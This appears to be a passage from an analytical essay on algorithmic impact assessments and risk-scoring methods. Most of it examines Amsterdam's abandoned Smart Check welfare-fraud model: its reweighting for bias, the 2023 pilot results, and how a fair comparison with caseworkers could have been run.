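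The direct evidence about AI teams mostly concerns missing expertise. Murphy and Matthews cite 2021 work by Rakova and colleagues in which practitioners were unsure how to turn principles such as fairness into specific tests. They also cite a survey of experts who saw weaknesses in how organisations apply traditional risk management to AI. In a hospital, the doctors may understand the medical risk and the data scientists may understand the model, but no one may understand both. This makes bad estimates more likely, though they could be too high as well as too low.

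Murphy and Matthews support their case with a list of expensive failures, including Zillow's $304 million loss after its pricing algorithm overvalued homes. They don't report what risk scores the companies had given these systems, so the losses cannot show that the scores were too low. Well-known failures are also a biased sample, because outsiders rarely hear about it when a company overestimates a risk and abandons a useful system. Testing the claim would require risk scores from before launch and measurements of harm afterwards for a large set of systems, including ones that caused no scandal.

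### Two attempts to make the scores more objective

Murphy and Matthews propose replacing general impressions with 64 observable factors. For example, the assessor checks whether anyone has tested for bias, how diverse the affected population is and whether there have been earlier incidents, rather than asking how likely a biased outcome is. As a rule of thumb, each relevant factor adds one point to a rating that starts at 1. In their example, a system that exposes valuable and very sensitive data about many users gets an impact rating of at least 4.

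This gives a reviewer something specific to dispute, which is better than an unexplained 2. But some of the factors depend on how hard an organisation has looked for problems. Before 2019, a hospital would probably have found no recorded bias incidents involving the cost algorithm, because nobody had published a comparison of the algorithm's scores with patients' health. The rating would have been lower because the harm had gone unnoticed.

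The method also keeps the multiplication and adds a third rating, for how well the organisation's controls work:

risk score = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness/5)

If a team gives its controls the top rating of 5, the last term is zero, so the risk scores zero even if its likelihood and impact are both 5. A trivial risk, with all three ratings at 1, scores 0.8 and ranks higher. A team that is too confident about its controls, such as staff who are supposed to catch the system's mistakes, can therefore give its worst risk the lowest score. Anyone who uses the formula should at least record the score before controls and require test results for a high control rating.

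*Algorithmic bias risk management* (Bogdanov, Etti and colleagues, 2025), a workbook published by Estonia's justice ministry, uses less arithmetic in its early stages. An organisation first describes the system, its goals and the people it affects. The organisation then sets out each use of the system, evaluates the threats of bias and decides how to deal with them.

Two of the workbook's questions would have been useful in earlier cases. Staff must record the system's direct goal separately from the reason for wanting it. Comparing those two answers for the hospital algorithm would have revealed the proxy. Staff must also record whether users simply confirm the system's recommendation or work out their own decision. That answer may be inaccurate, but the organisation can test it later.

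Other parts of the method could weaken an assessment. The system's owner is responsible for the description but may delegate it to the contractor building the system, which has an interest in a favourable result. Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest saving time by combining uses that involve similar people or the same algorithm. This is sensible for two nearly identical forms but would be a mistake for two jobs with different applicants, for the same reason that pooled audits are misleading.

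No published evidence shows that either method predicts harm. Murphy and Matthews acknowledge that theirs still needs testing in real organisations, including on whether it reduces incidents. The Estonian team tested its method and used the instructions to address questions that came up, such as how many uses to describe. The test provides evidence about whether people can fill in the workbook, but not about whether systems with high scores cause more harm.

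### The case for filling in forms

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms*, which draws on a trial in British health care, defends impact assessments as a way to turn principles into practice and make organisations accountable. This defence does not depend on accurate scores, because a team that has to name the people a system affects may notice, before it signs a contract, that it has no data about some of them.

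A form also leaves a record. Researchers could criticise the assumptions behind Canada's visa system because the immigration department had published them, but nobody could reconstruct how Barcelona's employment analysts chose their shortlists. Canada's directive makes a senior official in each department responsible for the assessment, so people know whom to question when the answers turn out to be wrong.

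These benefits depend on how the organisation uses the answers. In *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Young and Kneese (2025) discuss a computer-vision pilot in San José, California, and ask who pays for an assessment and how the organisation responds to its evidence. If a department can launch a system regardless of what the form reveals, the record will mainly help people who complain later.

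Canada is well placed to test whether its scores match actual outcomes, because it has published assessments with levels attached and departments have to monitor the outcomes of their systems. The Treasury Board Secretariat could compare levels with the share of decisions that people successfully challenge, the length of delays and the error rates for different groups. It could also add a question to the form asking how many people in each group the department expects the system to treat wrongly in its first year. That estimate, unlike a level, could be compared directly with the result.

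## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model, tested and abandoned

Amsterdam assessed a model for screening welfare applications, published the benefits it expected, and compared them with the results of a 2023 pilot on real applicants. The pilot did not produce the expected benefits, and the city abandoned the model, whereas Britain kept using its benefit-fraud model after finding disparities.

### The childcare benefits scandal

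Amsterdam's officials wanted to avoid repeating the national childcare benefit scandal. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to estimate which applications for childcare benefit contained errors. One of its dozens of indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. According to *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021), the data protection authority's decision to fine the finance minister, non-Dutch applicants who also matched other indicators were more likely to face a manual check. The model used nationality from at least March 2016 until October 2018.

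Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the tax authority then suspended the benefits of people the model selected and investigated them. Even a missing signature could lead to a demand for a large sum, payable at once, and some families lost their homes. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer, and officials could not see what had produced a score. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned in 2021. The model was only part of the cause, because the rules treated small mistakes as fraud and could ruin a family however the authority had selected it.

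The minister accepted that the authority had never properly justified the nationality indicator. Amnesty International found that the authority had not assessed the risks to human rights before using the model. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the government had no basic requirements for algorithms until its auditors wrote some in 2021. Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reported that the data protection authority was still warning that "very little has changed".

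### What Smart Check was for

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would select applications for investigation in the caseworker's place. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of investigations and avoid bias. It projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

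Much of what outsiders know about the model comes from an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and Trouw. The city gave the journalists the model and its documents. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests that officials ran on the real data, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, but the differences did not change the main findings.

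Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes Smart Check as an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up separate contributions from its inputs so staff can see what raised a score. It had 15 inputs, including previous benefits, assets, income, housing and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender and nationality, and avoided postcodes because they can stand in for ethnicity. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, an investigator then checked whether the case deserved a full investigation, a second investigator carried it out, and another employee made the decision.

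The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in the ordinary process. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

The consulting firm Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission approved the project. The city also assessed the project's effects on privacy and human rights, and used the Court of Audit's framework.

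In March 2022, the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, advised the city to stop the project. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's account of the project, the council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud and objected to the lack of democratic control. It also thought that processing everyone's personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables but continued with the model.

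### Whom the first model wrongly flagged

The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were nearly twice as likely as those with a Western one. Lighthouse Reports gives the nationality comparison as Dutch versus non-Dutch applicants.

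| First model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |

The city chose to equalise the second row, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share. The city reasoned that needless investigations are a burden that every group should bear equally.

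The city's measure understates the gap for innocent people. It shows the model as 29% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one, but among applicants with nothing worth investigating, the figure was 70%. The table implies that 60% of the non-Dutch group and 47% of the Dutch group counted as worth investigating, so a smaller share of the non-Dutch group could be wrongly flagged. If the city had brought the share of each group it wrongly flagged to exactly 15%, the model would still have flagged 37% of innocent non-Dutch applicants and 28% of innocent Dutch ones.

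### How reweighting works

The model did not use nationality, so this bias must have come through its other inputs or the labels. The city tried to remove the bias by giving more weight in training to Western applicants who were worth investigating and to non-Western applicants who were not, and less to the rest.

An invented set of 1,000 files shows the effect of a standard version of this method.

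| | Worth investigating | Weight | Not worth investigating | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western (600 files) | 240 | 1.20 | 360 | 0.87 |
| Non-Western (400 files) | 240 | 0.80 | 160 | 1.30 |

Overall, 48% of the files were worth investigating, but the share was 40% for Western applicants and 60% for non-Western ones. Of the 600 Western applicants, 240 were worth investigating, compared with 288 at the overall rate, so each of those 240 gets a weight of 288/240, or 1.2. After weighting, the share is 48% in both groups.

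Suppose 20% of the Western applicants and 70% of the non-Western ones have lived at several addresses, and that within each group this is unrelated to errors. In the unweighted files, 54% of people with several addresses are worth investigating, compared with 44% of the others, so a model would learn to treat several addresses as a warning sign. With the weights, both figures become 48%, so the false signal disappears.

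The method treats the difference between 40% and 60% as something the model should not learn. That is right if caseworkers caused the difference by applying a lower standard of suspicion to one group. If the difference is partly real, the model may lose some accuracy.

After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants in the city's existing data. The city did not correct for anything else, and the gap between men and women remained. The gap between parents and other applicants grew, as did the gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The COMPAS theorem rules out equality on every measure at once, but a better model can still narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports overstates this limit when it describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed.

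Internal tests also suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city wrote in the Algorithm Register that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process for almost all sensitive characteristics, chose cases better than staff did, and led to fewer unnecessary investigations.

### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The next table shows which group each process was more likely to flag wrongly.

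| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, existing data | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women |

In the pilot, the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also increased the number of investigations, although the city wanted fewer. Its flags were hardly more likely to be right than the caseworkers'. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project.

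The city's evaluation was more favourable. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. Both accounts could be right if "fewer false positives" meant a smaller share of wrong flags, which the pilot was supposed to achieve. Suppose caseworkers would have flagged 112 of the 1,600 applicants, 56 of them wrongly, and the model flagged 200, 96 of them wrongly. The share of wrong flags would fall from 50% to 48%, but 40 more people would face a needless investigation.

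### Why the correction failed on new applicants

The model was trained on data about people whom caseworkers already suspected, and new applicants were a different population. A correction that is right for the training data can be too strong for new applicants. Suppose that, on the old data, an uncorrected model wrongly flags 10 of every 100 Western applicants and 20 of every 100 non-Western ones. Reweighting brings both figures to 15, which raises the Western rate by half and cuts the non-Western rate by a quarter. If the uncorrected model would have wrongly flagged 12 of every 100 new applicants in both groups, the same proportional changes produce 18 for Western applicants and 9 for non-Western ones, which reverses the original bias.

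This cannot fully explain the results for men and women, because that gap also reversed between the existing data and the pilot, even though the city never corrected for sex. Possible explanations include chance and a change in who applied.

The labels may also have contributed. The pilot's wrong flags fell disproportionately on women and Dutch nationals, as the caseworkers' wrong flags had. The city relied on investigators' judgement to decide which flags were wrong. The same pattern would appear in both if investigators cleared women and Dutch applicants more readily than others, regardless of whether the model or a caseworker had flagged them. There is no direct evidence that they did.

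In the earlier test, investigators had re-examined only the applications that the first model flagged. The reweighted model would have flagged some different people, so when the city judged the correction a success, it may not have had results from a new investigation of them.

The increase in investigations is easier to explain. About half the cases in the training data were worth investigating. If the true share among all applicants was 7%, and applicants differed from the training cases in no other way, a score of 0.56 would mean only about a 9% probability that a case was worth investigating. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low and that raising it would have been easy. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but not necessarily the bias.

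### Comparing the model with caseworkers

Amsterdam tested its existing process for bias, which few organisations do. Without that test, the city might have assumed that dropping the model would protect everyone. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, told the journalists that going back to caseworkers was itself a decision, because their process has biases too.

A fair comparison would have the model and a caseworker judge the same applications separately. Investigators would then examine every application that either had flagged, without knowing which had flagged it. They would also need to check a random sample of the remaining applications for errors that both had missed.

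The comparison should also allow the model and the caseworkers the same number of flags. Suppose caseworkers flag 70 of 1,000 applications, and 32 of those (46%) contain errors. The model flags 120, and 48 of those (40%) contain errors, so it looks worse. But if 36 of the model's 70 highest-scoring applications contain errors, it finds more errors than the caseworkers for the same number of investigations.

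Amsterdam's data allowed only part of this. Before the pilot, the city could compare the groups that the model and the old process wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports says the city could not do this during the pilot because the model had completely replaced the old process, but the Pulitzer Center's article says a person reviewed each application alongside the model. If so, the city could have made a proper comparison, provided it recorded the reviewers' choices before they saw the model's.

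### What the numbers support

The city's defenders can say that careful assessment worked, because Amsterdam found a problem after 1,600 applications, whereas the tax authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. The project cost the city an estimated €535,000, including Deloitte's fee, which is less than it had projected saving in three months.

But the pilot deserves most of the credit. The official reviewers had approved the project, and the test on existing data had wrongly suggested that the correction would hold. The city could have learned about the reversal with less risk by letting the reweighted model score new applications while caseworkers still chose whom to investigate. Investigators could then have checked the model's flags without consequences, as they had for the first model.

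Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, draws the opposite conclusion. He told officials that even if reweighting helped migrants overall, the model could still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. The pilot was too small to test this. If a quarter of the applicants were migrant women and the model wrongly flagged 7% of them, that would be 28 people, or about three in each of ten equally sized districts. With so few cases, the city could not have shown that the model was fair to these groups, but the pilot does not show that it was unfair to them either. It would be just as hard to test whether caseworkers treat these groups fairly.

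Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that discrimination by algorithms is almost impossible to prevent completely, partly because it can be established only after it has happened. Amnesty wants governments to ban this kind of risk profiling. Computer Weekly reports that Sweden suspended a similar system in November 2025 after investigations found that it disproportionately and wrongly flagged marginalised groups. These are serious reasons for caution, but one failed correction in Amsterdam is weak evidence that every such model must fail. De Zwart's other objection, which does not depend on the bias results, was that the city had not shown the model to be useful enough to justify the risk. He suggested building a model to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied, where a mistake might mean only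 that someone receives an unnecessary letter.

The pilot was probably too small to show whether the model was biased. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 61 women and 50 men, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large (22%) more than a quarter of the time. With 176 women and 144 men wrongly flagged, the same gap would be just statistically significant. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year of testing.

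Even that might not have shown whether the model chose cases better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in precision from 50% to 60%, the city would need about 385 flags from each process. Caseworkers flagged 7% of applications, so they would have to review about 5,500 to produce that many flags. Another year at the pilot's pace would have brought in roughly 4,000 to 6,000 applications, so the model and the caseworkers would both have had to judge nearly all of them.

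The city had justified the model by promising fewer investigations and better choices, but the pilot produced more investigations with little sign of better choices. That was a good reason not to use this version, even without proof of discrimination, though it did not rule out a later one with a higher threshold.

Groot Wassink gave a different reason, which was that the city could not rule out unwanted discrimination with certainty. Its caseworkers could not meet that standard either. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, a draft letter to the city council from 2024, lists the safeguards on their decisions. A second person checks each decision, and staff can take a course on working without prejudice. The letter also reports that only four complaints since 2020 had the word "discrimination" in their description, but, as with New York's hiring law, a lack of complaints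 is weak reassurance. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.
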